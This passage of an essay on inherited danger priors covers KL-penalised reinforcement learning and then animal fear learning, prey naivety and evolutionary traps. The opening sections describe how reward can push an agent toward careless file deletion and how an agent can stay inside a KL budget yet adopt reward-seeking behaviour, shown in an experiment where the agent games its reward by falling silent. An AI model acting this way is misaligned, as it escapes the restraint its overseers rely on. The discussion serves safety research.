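Here π₀ is the pretrained model, x is the situation, y is a response, R is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as a form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward in place of evidence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this kind of training as preserving the original policy while "exponentially tilting it by the reward".

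Suppose an agent has to free disk space. After pretraining, it checks the files first 99% of the time and deletes them without checking 1% of the time. Deleting without checking earns 0.5 more reward because it is quicker and the reward doesn't account for lost files. The middle column of the table shows the result of further training. The last column shows the result when developers first remove or rewrite most of the text in which people delete files carelessly, which makes deleting without checking 100 times rarer before further training.

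| Strength of the penalty (β) | Careless deletion after training, starting from 1% | Starting from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 69% |

The reward shifts the odds just as evidence would, even though finishing quickly is not evidence that the deleted files were worthless. Filtering the training text gives the agent a better starting point, which is enough when the penalty is strong but not when it is weak. Only a probability of exactly zero would stay the same whatever the reward, and a model that learns from examples rarely has good reason to assign one.

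Filtering could also remove useful warnings, because a model learns the consequences of careless deletion from accounts of people who did it. Rewriting these accounts to make the consequences plain would probably be better than removing them. Adding material can help too. Zhou and colleagues found that extra training on laboratory safety substantially improved smaller models, but letting models look up reference documents often made their answers worse.

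### Staying close to an imitator in unfamiliar situations

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty can fail even when it is strong. Hutter is one of the four researchers, so some of the same people have argued both for pure imitation and against relying on an imitator as a restraint.

An agent can stay fairly close to a model that imitates a person and still act nothing like the person, because KL divergence depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose the caretaker never opens the steam valve, and a model that imitates her gives opening it a probability of 0.1% because its training data isn't enough to rule it out. The model is an excellent imitation, since the caretaker's KL divergence from it is only 0.001 nats. An agent that always opens the valve has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the model, which a moderate penalty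 might allow, but its divergence from the caretaker is infinite because she would never open it.

Their theorem shows that this gap is widest in new situations. It concerns an ideal imitator that starts from the universal prior, with its preference for short programs. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is another that agrees with it until some event E that has never happened, and from then on seeks as much reward as possible. The additional program length is

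$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d$$

K(U) is the length of the shortest program for the reward, and K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event E. The third term covers a number that sets how much reward to aim for, and d is a small constant for the code that searches for a plan. Because E has never happened, both hypotheses fit the past equally well, as "harmless door" and "fatal door" did for the robot. The imitator must therefore keep a share of roughly 2^(−Δ) for the hypothesis that switches.

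If Δ is 20 bits, that share is about one in a million. A pure imitator would almost never act on it, so the theorem doesn't contradict the argument that imitation is safe. But a reward-seeking agent can adopt it for a one-time penalty of about 14 nats, which doesn't grow however long it runs. This holds even if the people the agent learned from would never behave that way.

Training on more human data hardly helps. Truly new events become more complicated to describe as the data grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Filtering the data does not remove the problem, because the bound does not depend on what the people in the data did. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that were in no data set.

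The theorem assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which no real model is. It proves that a high-reward policy with a low penalty exists, not that training will find it. The result matters only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, a premise Cohen and colleagues take from earlier work.

They tested part of the mechanism on Mixtral, then close to the best language model available. Mixtral played a student, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played a teacher who earned more reward for more positive replies. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. It learned to say nothing, after which the student tended to say nothing back, and the scoring program gave empty replies a neutral 0.5.

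The agent used most of its budget early, to switch to silence, and staying silent then used very little more. With 10 nats it could adopt behaviour that the original model gave odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you". Another language model preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. The failure is harmless, but it shows that an agent can move far from human behaviour while staying within its permitted distance from an imitator. The researchers add that the simplicity of silence did not come from its being optimal, so the experiment does not test that step of the theory.

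As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every reasonably plausible hypothesis about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the caretaker never opens the valve under one of these hypotheses, the imitator gives that action zero probability, and no reward can raise it. When the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and ideally the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an agent that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the person.

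Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model, and the imitator may often decline to act. It would stop an agent from doing what people would never do, but that protects against an unknown danger only by luck, as the cleaner's routine did.

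## How did evolution give animals their fears?

Evolution gave many animals something that works like a danger prior, without a designer, mentor or written warning. It takes more than one form. Some fears are fixed responses that work the first time an animal needs them. Many animals, for example, take cover from predators they have never met. In prepared learning, an animal inherits only a readiness to learn some associations much faster than others. Taste aversion is an extreme case, in which one illness can put an animal, such as a rat, off a flavour for months.

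### How deaths turn into fears

An animal cannot learn from its own death, but deaths can change which genes are common in a population. Suppose one animal in 10,000 carries a gene variant that makes it freeze when it sees a snake, and carriers leave 0.4% more offspring on average because snakes kill fewer of them. The odds of carrying the variant then grow by 0.4% each generation, from 1 to 9,999 at the start to about 1 to 185 after 1,000 generations, 1 to 3 after 2,000 and 16 to 1 after 3,000. This illustrative calculation leaves out chance, which often eliminates a rare variant early.

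Natural selection multiplies the odds of a fitter variant in the same way that Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis favoured by evidence. But a single agent that makes a fatal mistake can't try again, whereas a large population loses some of its members and the survivors' descendants keep the benefit. Births let a species continue after these deaths, roughly as resets let a learning algorithm continue after a failure.

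Snakes have probably killed enough primates for natural selection to favor a fear of them. Landová, Peléšková and colleagues (2020), in *Venomous snakes elicit stronger fear than nonvenomous ones*, cite a four-year study of chimpanzees in Senegal that recorded 142 encounters with snakes of 14 species. Among the Agta, a hunter-gatherer people in the Philippines, pythons attacked a quarter of the men over four decades and killed six. Venomous snakes still kill an estimated 81,000 to 138,000 people a year.

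### Responses that need no learning

A dark disc that grows quickly overhead makes a laboratory mouse freeze or run for shelter, although the mouse has never met a hawk. Laboratory rats avoid the smell of a cat even though their ancestors have lived in cages for many generations. According to *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Öhman and Mineka, 2001), such a defence needs at least a perceptual system that identifies the threat and a reflex that moves the animal away from it. A mouse with these two parts can flee from a hawk without representing what a hawk is.

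Such responses protect an animal on its first encounter with a danger, which learning cannot do. They require a sign that is easy to detect and has stayed reliable over many generations. A rapidly growing shadow usually means that something is approaching fast, so the mouse needs no separate response for each species of bird. But it also often hides when there is no danger.

Öhman and Mineka argue that more complex nervous systems gained flexibility because a state of fear came between a sign of danger and the reaction to it. A frightened animal can freeze, flee or attack, depending on the circumstances. It can also learn to fear the faint sound or smell that comes before a predator's strike, and so start defending itself sooner.

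### Poisoned bait and bright, noisy water

Rats are hard to poison because they distrust new food and rarely eat enough of a bait the first time to die from it. Riley, Manke and Huang (2022), in *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse*, trace research on this problem to attempts to control rodents during the Second World War. In one early study, Rzóska fed rats a food base mixed with poison. Rats that ate this bait avoided it in later trials but readily ate the same poison in a new base. Rzóska concluded that they had connected their illness with the food base, not the poison.

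This conclusion would usually be right in the wild, because a toxic kind of berry always contains its poison. An experimenter who moves the poison from one food to another breaks the link between food and poison that the rats' ancestors could rely on.

In the early 1950s, John Garcia and his co-workers noticed something similar while studying radiation. Rats that had drunk from plastic bottles during exposure later avoided water from plastic bottles but drank from glass ones, probably because the plastic gave the water a taste. The team then gave rats saccharin-sweetened water during exposure. The rats had liked this water before, but after a single pairing with radiation they drank much less of it for over 30 days. A higher dose of radiation produced a stronger aversion.

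Illness from food often begins long after the meal, so an animal that connected only events a few seconds apart would often miss the cause. Garcia's team found that rats still learned to avoid a drink when the cause of the illness came 75 minutes after it. *Another Example of Conditioned Taste Aversion* (Nakai, Totani and colleagues, 2020) reports that other researchers produced the aversion with a single pairing and a delay of 24 hours.

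Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested whether rats would connect any cue with any harm. Eelen (2018), in *Classical Conditioning*, an essay first published in Dutch in 1980, describes the design. Thirsty rats drank salty water from a tube that set off a light and a noise whenever they touched it. While drinking, one group received X-rays, which made them ill. A second group's water contained lithium chloride, a poisonous salt that rats cannot distinguish from harmless salt. A third group received an electric shock two seconds after drinking.

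After several days of this, the experimenters separated the cues, giving the rats either flavoured water without the light and noise or plain water with them. The rats that had been ill drank much less of the flavoured water but still drank the bright, noisy water. The rats that had received shocks did the opposite.

Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. Some reviewers thought it had too many treatments, others too few, and one complained that nobody knew how X-rays worked as a punishment. So the team repeated the experiment with food pellets that varied in size or flavour. *Cues* (Garcia, McGowan and colleagues, 1968) reported the same crossed pattern.

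| Experiment | Harm | What the rats learned to avoid | What they went on accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Illness | Flavour | Light and noise |
| Water | Shock | Light and noise | Flavour |
| Pellets | Illness | Flavour | Size |
| Pellets | Shock | Size | Flavour |

The crossed pattern of results rules out the simplest explanations. If flavour were easier to notice, the shocked rats should have avoided it too. If rats learned more from illness than from shock, the ill rats should have learned more about every cue. The rats seem to have expected particular causes to go with particular harms. Eelen considers the methods of the 1966 article rather weak, but accepts that independent replications have shown the effect to be real.

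Animals with much simpler nervous systems can learn in a similar way. Nakai and colleagues describe experiments in which pond snails tasted a sugar solution and then a bitter solution that makes them withdraw. After several pairings, the sugar no longer made the snails feed, and this lasted at least a month. A single pairing was enough for about 40% of them. Snails starved for five days before training did not show the aversion at first, but they did after a week of feeding and another day without food. So they had learned the aversion, and extreme hunger had probably outweighed it.

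### Prepared learning as a prior

Martin Seligman, an American psychologist, once ate filet mignon with béarnaise sauce and was sick that night. The cause turned out to be flu, but he could no longer stand the look or taste of the sauce. Eelen asks why Seligman connected his illness with the sauce and not with the meat, the drinks, the restaurant or the other guests. They all preceded the illness, so he could not have singled out the sauce from that evening's evidence alone.

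One way to read the difference is as a prior over which causes go with which harms. Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

$$\text{odds afterwards} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{illness} \mid \text{the cue causes illness})}{P(\text{illness} \mid \text{the cue does not})}$$

A rat hears an unfamiliar tone while it drinks an unfamiliar flavour, and then falls ill. Suppose, for illustration, that the rat starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a new flavour causes illness, and 1 to 9,999 that a tone does. Suppose also that illness follows 60% of drinks when a cue causes it and 3% when it doesn't. One bout of illness then multiplies both odds by 20.

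| Cue | Odds before | After one illness | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New flavour | 1 to 9 | About 2 to 1 | 44 to 1 | 18,000 to 1 |
| Tone | 1 to 9,999 | About 1 to 500 | 1 to 25 | 16 to 1 |

One bout of illness is equal evidence against the flavour and the tone, but it gives the rat good reason to avoid the flavour and almost none to avoid the tone, because the rat starts with higher odds for the flavour. The tone would become a strong suspect only after four bouts, which the rat might not survive. A rat that started with equal odds for every cue would have to suspect everything it had noticed that day equally. For a sudden pain in the feet, the odds would have to favour the tone instead, so the prior must cover pairs of causes and harms, not causes alone.

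The same reading explains why rats are slow to develop an aversion to a flavour they have already tasted several times without harm, which psychologists call latent inhibition. With the figures above, each safe drink multiplies the odds that the flavour causes illness by 0.4/0.97, or about 0.41. Five safe drinks lower the odds from 1:9 to about 1:755, and one illness then raises them only to about 1:38, so the rat can reasonably attribute the illness to something else.

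Eelen argues that taste aversion is less special than it first appears, because it follows the general rules of association. One of these is blocking, in which an animal that has already learned that one signal predicts a harm learns little about a second signal added to the first. In an experiment by Rudy, Iwens and Best, rats learned that a black cage preceded nausea. When the experimenters then added the taste of saccharin, the rats did not connect it with the nausea. Eelen thinks an artificial association should not so easily block one that evolution had prepared.

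This is evidence against a mechanism that responds only to taste, but it fits a prior reasonably well. If the rat starts with a low probability that the cage causes nausea, repeated pairings can still raise it. Once the rat has a good explanation for its nausea, it has little reason to attribute the nausea to the saccharin.

Eelen also suggests that animals may connect events partly because the events are similar or close in space. A taste and a stomach ache both develop slowly inside the body, whereas a flash and a shock are both sudden and come from outside. On this view, rats may have inherited a general expectation that causes resemble their effects, rather than specific knowledge of poison. That expectation would still be a prior, but it would apply to more than food.

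Taste aversions also persist partly because an animal that refuses a flavour never discovers that the flavour is safe. Nakai and colleagues report that when experimenters made animals drink the flavoured water, the aversion faded at almost the same rate as other learned responses. The cautious agent in the button example likewise kept its belief by staying put.

### Monkeys that watched other monkeys

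An animal can also learn about a danger from another animal's reaction, without being bitten or poisoned. Rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory are not initially afraid of snakes, but they become afraid after watching a monkey that is. In experiments reported by Mineka and Cook, the more fear the monkey being watched showed towards the snake, the more fear the observer showed while watching. A single session was enough to give observers a significant fear of snakes.

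One of their experiments separated lasting fear from passing distress. All the observers were distressed in the first session, but in later sessions only those who could see the snake as well as the frightened monkey still showed fear. Mineka and Cook suggest that the sight of another monkey's fear soon loses its effect, and that the continuing reaction reflects the observer's own new fear of the snake.

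Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested whether monkeys would learn to fear anything that frightened another monkey. Because live monkeys that fear flowers are hard to find, they spliced videotapes of frightened monkeys so that the animals appeared to be reacting to toy snakes, a toy crocodile or flowers. Monkeys that watched the tapes learned to fear the toy snakes but not the flowers.

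The observers learned their fear of snakes rather than being born with it, but they did not copy every fear they saw. They accepted evidence much more readily for some objects than for others. A toy was enough to trigger the learning, so this readiness must respond to a rough appearance and not to actual danger. An observer can acquire a fear this way without risk, and it needs only one companion that has already learned it.

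### Preparedness theory and the fear module

Seligman proposed in 1971 that human phobias arise in a similar way. According to his preparedness theory, evolution has prepared people to learn to fear things that threatened their ancestors. According to *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* (Ney, Luck and colleagues, 2022), the theory predicts that people should learn these fears faster, lose them more slowly, and keep them even when told there is no danger. The theory would explain why phobias of snakes and heights are more common than phobias of motorcycles, which kill far more people in most modern cities.

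Öhman and Mineka extended this into the idea of a fear module, a partly independent system of brain and behaviour that evolved to deal with life-threatening situations. They give it four characteristics:

- It is selective, responding most readily to things that regularly threatened mammals' ancestors.
- It is automatic, so it can start a response before the person is aware of the threat.
- It is encapsulated, meaning that conscious thought has little influence on it once it has started. A visitor may jump back from a snake behind glass despite knowing that it cannot get out.
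- It has its own neural circuit, centred on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that mammals share.

The module is therefore more than a Bayesian prior. A Bayesian agent would take account of a reliable statement that the glass is unbreakable, while an encapsulated system largely ignores it. Öhman and Mineka see this as an advantage when a threat develops too quickly for deliberation. They also caution that none of the four characteristics by itself proves that evolution produced the module.

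Some early support came from patients' records. In three studies, covering 69 cases in London, 88 in Sri Lanka and 49 in Scotland, raters judged how dangerous the objects of patients' phobias would have been to people before modern technology, on a scale of 1 to 5. Most of the phobias scored 4 or 5. Another team, using a different method, reached somewhat different conclusions. Hindsight can also bias such ratings, since it is easy to imagine how almost any common fear might once have been useful.

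### Testing the theory with pictures and shocks

Laboratory tests on people usually measure sweating, which increases with arousal. Participants look at pictures of snakes and spiders or of flowers and mushrooms. Experimenters pair one picture with a mild electric shock and show another without a shock, until the first produces a stronger skin response. They then stop the shocks and measure how quickly the difference disappears, a process called extinction. If the theory is right, the response to snakes and spiders should last longer. The same would follow from a prior, because a cue that starts with higher odds of danger needs more harmless presentations to lower those odds.

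Öhman's group and others reported this result from the mid-1970s onwards. Landová and colleagues also cite experiments in which telling participants that no more shocks would come removed the response to neutral pictures but not to snakes and spiders. But Ney and colleagues cite several more recent experiments in which the instruction did reduce learned fear of animals. One comparison found the same reduction for guns as for snakes and spiders, although guns are far too recent for evolution to have prepared people to fear them. The experimenters took this as support for a cultural explanation.

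In 2018 Åhs and co-authors published a systematic review of 32 extinction experiments from 23 studies, with 1,887 participants in total. Ten experiments found that responses to snakes and spiders lasted longer, and 22 did not. The reviewers concluded that preparedness theory does not explain the origin of phobias.

A count of this kind can mislead when the experiments are small, because a real but modest effect will often fail to reach statistical significance, and the failure will look like evidence against it. Del Giudice reanalysed the review in *Åhs et al.’s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, corrected some of the coding, and counted 11 significant results in 26 tests. The number of tests is lower because six experiments shared one test and another study never ran the relevant one.

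Del Giudice estimated that the effect explained about 3.5% of the relevant variation in skin responses, or 1.2% when he excluded the studies by Öhman's group. If the smaller figure is right, a typical experiment with 54 participants would detect the effect between 27% and 54% of the time. His middle estimate was 36%, at which 26 tests of a real effect would produce about nine significant results, close to the 11 he counted. The distribution of the significant results also suggested that selective publication alone had not produced them.

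He concludes that the data tentatively support a real effect, but one that is much smaller than the first experiments indicated and may be too weak to explain phobias. He recommends large, preregistered experiments, with 100 to 230 participants for an effect of this size.

The evidence from people is therefore much weaker than the evidence from rats. The crossed pattern in Garcia's experiments was clear from how much the rats drank, while the human effect is hard to separate from noise. The skin experiments may also be a poor test, because the shocks are unpleasant but harmless and adults have had decades to form opinions about snakes.

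Results for angry faces are also mixed. Ney and colleagues combined data from 157 people who had learned to expect a shock with either an angry or a neutral face. Participants learned equally quickly in both cases, contrary to one of Seligman's predictions, but the response to angry faces took longer to fade, as he had predicted.

### Snakes, spiders and six-month-old infants

Several researchers have studied infants because they have had little time to learn that other people dislike spiders. Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, measured the pupils of six-month-olds in Sweden, since pupils widen with arousal as well as in dim light. They matched the pictures they showed for colour, brightness and size, and the parents wore opaque glasses so that their reactions could not influence the child.

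In the first study, the pupils of 16 infants widened by an average of 0.14 mm for spiders and 0.03 mm for flowers. The same infants' pupils widened by an average of 0.16 mm for both snakes and fish. This could be because infants react to animals in general, or because the snakes aroused them so much that the effect carried over to the fish, which looked similar and appeared in the same sequence.

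To separate these explanations, Hoehl and colleagues showed only snakes to one new group of 16 infants and only fish to another. The infants' pupils widened by 0.29 mm for snakes and 0.17 mm for fish. They conclude that an evolved mechanism makes infants sensitive to both snakes and spiders. However, the difference between snakes and fish only just reached statistical significance, and the groups were small. The spider result is harder to interpret because the researchers compared spiders with flowers, not with a harmless animal.

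Wide pupils don't necessarily indicate fear. In an earlier experiment, seven-month-olds' pupils widened more for happy faces than for fearful ones when the faces appeared very briefly. Thrasher and LoBue showed infants aged six to nine months videos of snakes and elephants and measured how strongly they blinked when startled. Frightened people usually startle more, but these infants startled less while watching snakes.

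Studies of behaviour give even less support to an inborn fear. Hoehl and colleagues cite work by LoBue and co-workers with live animals, which found little evidence that children aged 18 to 36 months feared or avoided snakes and spiders. Few children that young can have met enough snakes to have lost an earlier fear. Researchers more commonly think that infants pay special attention to these animals and easily learn to fear them if someone gives them reason to. This resembles what Cook and Mineka found in monkeys.

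Spiders are still a problem for the theory, because most species have never been a serious danger to people and it is not obvious why evolution would have prepared anyone to fear them. Rudolfová, Štolhoferová and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Do Spiders Ride on the Fear of Scorpions?* that people may have inherited a fear of scorpions that spreads to spiders because the two look alike. Scorpions sting about 1.5 million people a year and kill around 2,600.

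Researchers showed pairs of pictures to 65 people in Somaliland, where scorpions are common, and 67 in the Czech Republic, where they are not. Both groups looked longer at scorpions and spiders than at grasshoppers. When a scorpion appeared beside a spider, the Somali participants clearly looked more at the scorpion. The Czech participants did so less, and among Czech women the difference was not significant.

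A later experiment went against the idea. In *Attentional, emotional, and behavioral response toward spiders, scorpions, crabs, and snakes*, Landová, Štolhoferová and colleagues (2023) asked people to find a target on a screen while an animal appeared in the centre. Spiders and crabs slowed participants more if they were more afraid of spiders, but scorpions and snakes did not slow them significantly more. If fear of spiders came from a general fear of scorpions, scorpions should have slowed them more too. The researchers suggest that these participants may have mistaken the crabs for spiders.

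Other researchers attribute fear of spiders to disgust and an association with disease, and the question remains open. An inherited fear of spiders could persist even though most spiders are harmless, because running away from a harmless one wastes only a few seconds. For the same reason, it does monkeys little harm that their snake detector also responds to a toy.

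## What do inherited fears do when the danger is new?

Fearing a toy snake does a monkey little harm, but failing to fear a real predator can be fatal. Inherited fears respond to signs, such as a shape or a smell, that accompanied danger in the lives of an animal's ancestors. People have tested, mostly by accident, what happens without those signs by taking predators to continents and islands where they had never lived. Biologists call the failure to recognise an unfamiliar predator, or to respond well to it, prey naivety.

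Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic (2015), in *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté*, describe three levels, first proposed by Banks and Dickman:

- At level 1, the prey does not recognise the animal as a predator.
- At level 2, the prey recognises the predator but responds in the wrong way, for example by hiding from an animal that hunts by smell.
- At level 3, the prey responds sensibly, but the predator is too good a hunter.

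*Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* adds a fourth kind of naïveté, in which the prey overreacts and is harmed as a result, perhaps because it hides so long that it eats too little. Only level 1 is strictly a gap in the danger prior. At level 2 the animal knows what is dangerous but not which action is safe, and at level 3 better beliefs would not save it.

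### Bandicoots, dogs and dingoes

Bandicoots are small marsupials that dig for food in Australian gardens at night. European settlers brought domestic dogs and cats to Australia about 200 years ago, but dingoes, which are close relatives of domestic dogs, had reached the mainland about 4,000 years ago. If experience with a predator shapes inherited fear, mainland bandicoots should be wary of dogs but not of cats.

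*When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?* (Carthey and Banks, 2012) tested this by surveying households next to national parks in Sydney. Of the 197 yards analysed, 97 had no pets, 52 had dogs and 36 had cats. Dog owners were more than twice as likely as the others to report that they rarely or never saw fresh bandicoot diggings, while cats made no detectable difference. Most owners kept their dogs indoors at night, so the dogs probably hadn't simply chased the bandicoots away.

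Dingoes never reached Tasmania. In *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?*, Frank, Carthey and Banks (2016) asked 548 residents of Hobart, Tasmania, similar questions. The odds of seeing a bandicoot were 1.05 times as high in yards with dogs as in yards without them, and the odds of finding droppings were 1.46 times as high. The confidence intervals, 0.68 to 1.62 and 0.87 to 2.45, both include 1, the value that indicates no difference. The bandicoots had good reason to stay away, as there were 27 reports of pets killing them.

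The two surveys are less comparable than they look. The Sydney survey found an effect of dogs on bandicoot diggings, but no relation between pets and sightings of bandicoots. Frank and colleagues didn't ask about diggings in Hobart because other animals there leave similar holes. Sightings, the only measure of bandicoots that both surveys used, showed no effect of dogs in either city. The droppings are some evidence that Tasmanian bandicoots don't avoid dogs, but the contrast with the mainland is based on different measures and on one city in each place.

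Prey may fail to notice a new predator because its smell is unfamiliar. Carthey, Bucknall and colleagues (2017), in *Novel predators emit novel cues*, compared the chemicals given off by the urine, droppings and bedding of dingoes, dogs, foxes and cats with those of Australia's marsupial predators, quolls and Tasmanian devils. On a scale where a value near 0 means the two groups overlap completely and 1 means they are entirely separate, the difference was 0.54 for urine, 0.37 for droppings and 0.24 for bedding, all statistically significant. The urine and droppings of dingoes and dogs were indistinguishable, which fits the idea that living with dingoes prepared mainland bandicoots for dogs.

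No single chemical accounted for more than 2.6% of the difference between any two groups. This counts against the hope that all meat-eaters share a warning smell, but Carthey and colleagues measured the odours with instruments and did not test whether prey notice the differences.

Some prey do seem to recognise predators in general. Webster, Massaro and colleagues (2018), in *Native reptiles alter their foraging in the presence of the olfactory cues*, gave Australian lizards a choice between two arms of a maze, each with three insects, and sprayed one arm with a scent. Skinks ate an average of 0.62 insects in unscented arms and 0.13 in arms that smelled of a predator, while geckos ate 1.36 and 0.59. Both species reacted to the scents of foxes and cats much as they did to those of native predators, and the smell of a kangaroo did not put them off. The experiment does not establish whether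 the lizards inherited a general wariness, evolved a new one quickly or learned it.

### How long does naivety last?

In *Naïve prey exhibit reduced antipredator behavior and survivorship*, Martin (2014) compared wild crayfish in Louisiana with crayfish from farms, where the owners remove predatory fish. When he added water from a tank that had held a largemouth bass, wild crayfish spent about 80% of the time hiding in a pipe, while farmed ones did not change their behavior. He then tied 25 crayfish of each kind to stakes along the shores of five lakes. After 24 hours, about 45% of the wild crayfish and 15% of the farmed ones were still there.

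These crayfish share a long history with bass, so the wild ones are not protected by an inherited response that works without experience. The farmed crayfish show what Moseby and colleagues call ontogenetic naivety, which comes from an animal's own sheltered life, rather than evolutionary naivety, which comes from its ancestors' lack of contact with the predator. Farmed crayfish may also differ from wild ones in health or diet, and a tethered animal cannot flee far.

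Biologists disagree about how long prey remain naive to new predators. In *Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators*, Anton, Geraldi and colleagues (2020) combined studies from around the world and found naivety in the sea and in fresh water but not on land. They estimated that prey need around 200 generations to lose it. In *Prey naiveté to invasive lionfish Pterois volitans on Caribbean coral reefs*, Anton, Cure and colleagues (2016) had already reported naivety in at least eight species of Atlantic fish faced with lionfish from the Indo-Pacific.

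Wallach, Ramp and colleagues (2022), in *Savviness of prey to introduced predators*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about small mammals. They pooled 134 experiments from 26 studies, covering 36 prey species, and compared each animal's reaction to a predator's scent with its reaction to a control. The average difference was 0.6 standard deviations for both native and introduced predators. Wariness did not depend on how closely the introduced predator resembled a native one, or on how many generations the prey had lived with it. Wooster et al. (2024), in *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness*, reached a similar conclusion about foxes.

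The disagreement is partly about which animals to count. Wallach and colleagues included only wild prey that lived alongside the predator, and the shortest coexistence in their data was long enough for the prey to have learned or adapted. They accept that animals meeting a predator for the first time are often naive, and that naivety may have contributed to past extinctions, though nobody can now measure how wary an extinct species would have become. After people introduced the Nile perch, a large predatory fish, to Lake Victoria in the 1950s, about 40% of the lake's unique cichlid species disappeared within two decades, and researchers often blame naivety.

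Fear can also fade quickly once the danger is gone, because a watchful animal spends less time feeding. Wallach and colleagues cite northern quolls, small spotted marsupial predators, that had lived for 13 years on an island without dingoes or cats. These quolls reacted less to the scent of both than mainland quolls did. Other responses last much longer. Frank and colleagues describe wallabies whose ancestors had lived apart from predatory mammals for 9,500 years. The wallabies still tried to escape from a stuffed fox, but they ignored fox scent.

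### Evolutionary traps

In an evolutionary trap, a cue that once led animals to good choices now leads them to harmful ones. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) gives the example of gannets that follow fishing boats to eat discarded fish. The food is easy to get, so the birds learn to come back, but it is unsuitable for their chicks. Another of the paper's examples is people's appetite for sugar and fat, which presumably helped when both were scarce.

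The review explains why learning often fails to correct such mistakes, even though almost all animals can learn. To learn, an animal has to notice the cue, respond to it, experience the result and then change its behaviour, and a trap can break this sequence at any step.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Noticing the cue | Minnows in cloudy water cannot see a new predator well enough to learn about it |
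| Responding | A train arrives before the animal has time to get out of the way |
| Experiencing the result | A frog leaves after laying eggs and never sees the pond dry out and the tadpoles die |
| Changing behaviour | The gannet's meal is rewarding, so it has no reason to stop |

If the first mistake is fatal, as in the two-button case, learning cannot help that animal at all.

### Quolls and cane toads

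In 1935 people brought cane toads to Australia to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. Australia had no native toads, and many of its predators were unprepared for the poison in the toads' skin. A northern quoll attacks a large toad as it would a frog, and usually dies. Quoll populations collapsed as the toads spread across the north.

Taste aversion can protect a quoll only if it survives eating a toad. Curtis, de Barra and Aunger (2011), in *Disgust as an adaptive system for disease avoidance behaviour*, call this kind of learning efficient but risky for the same reason. The common planigale, a tiny relative of the quoll, usually survives its first toad and quickly learns to avoid them.

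Australian biologists therefore arranged a first encounter that quolls could survive. They fed captive quolls small dead toads containing a chemical that causes nausea, and the quolls that became ill then tended to avoid live toads. For wild quolls, they made sausages of toad meat with the same chemical. Suppose, for illustration, that a quoll's first large toad kills it 80% of the time, that 60% of quolls eat a bait beforehand, and that all of those quolls learn to avoid toads. The share of quolls that survive the arrival of toads then rises from 20% to 68%.

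In 2015 biologists released quolls in Kakadu National Park, where toads were already common. They had used baits to train some of the quolls to avoid toads. Toads killed nearly all the untrained quolls within days. The trained ones lived longer and some mated, but dingoes killed many of them and the new population did not last. The quolls came from a dingo-free island where conservationists had moved their ancestors to protect them from toads, and the years there had weakened their response to dingoes.

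More recent field results are encouraging for a different group of predators, large monitor lizards. Biologists working with Indigenous rangers in north-western Australia released young toads, too small to kill the lizards, ahead of the advancing adult toads. They reported in 2024 that the lizards persisted at those sites and almost disappeared elsewhere.

Training animals to avoid new predators has been harder. Trainers have frightened captive animals with rubber bands, water pistols and stuffed animals on wheels, but Moseby and colleagues knew of no case in which such training had improved survival against an introduced predator. A programme that exposed houbara bustards to a live predator did improve their survival. Moseby and colleagues propose releasing prey among a few real predators, so that the survivors learn and the wariest leave more offspring. Wallach and colleagues describe a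 group of burrowing bettongs, small relatives of kangaroos, that were exposed to cats and became warier within 18 months, and larger and faster within four years.

The toad baits and the controlled predators both depend on people who already understand the danger to supply the prior that evolution did not. The biologists knew which toads were deadly and what dose would make a quoll sick without killing it.

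### Guns, radiation and carbon monoxide

People have also created dangers that their ancestors never met. Guns are the easiest of these to learn about, because many people have seen or heard what they do. The comparison of guns with snakes described earlier suggests that ordinary cultural learning can produce what looks, in the laboratory, like an inherited fear. The loud noise of a gun also startles most animals, but *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* suggests that this may not help. An animal that startles at every sharp crack may never learn what the sound predicts.

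People cannot see, smell or feel radiation at doses that will later make them seriously ill. Garcia's irradiated rats avoided their sweetened water because they had inherited an expectation that illness comes from food, which led them to the wrong cause. Curtis and colleagues report the same error in people, some of whom develop a lasting dislike of foods they ate before chemotherapy.

Carbon monoxide, a gas produced by faulty heaters and car engines, has no colour or smell. It takes the place of oxygen in the blood but causes little feeling of suffocation, because the urge to breathe depends mainly on the level of carbon dioxide. A person who holds their breath feels desperate to breathe within a minute or two, while someone breathing carbon monoxide may get a headache and fall asleep.

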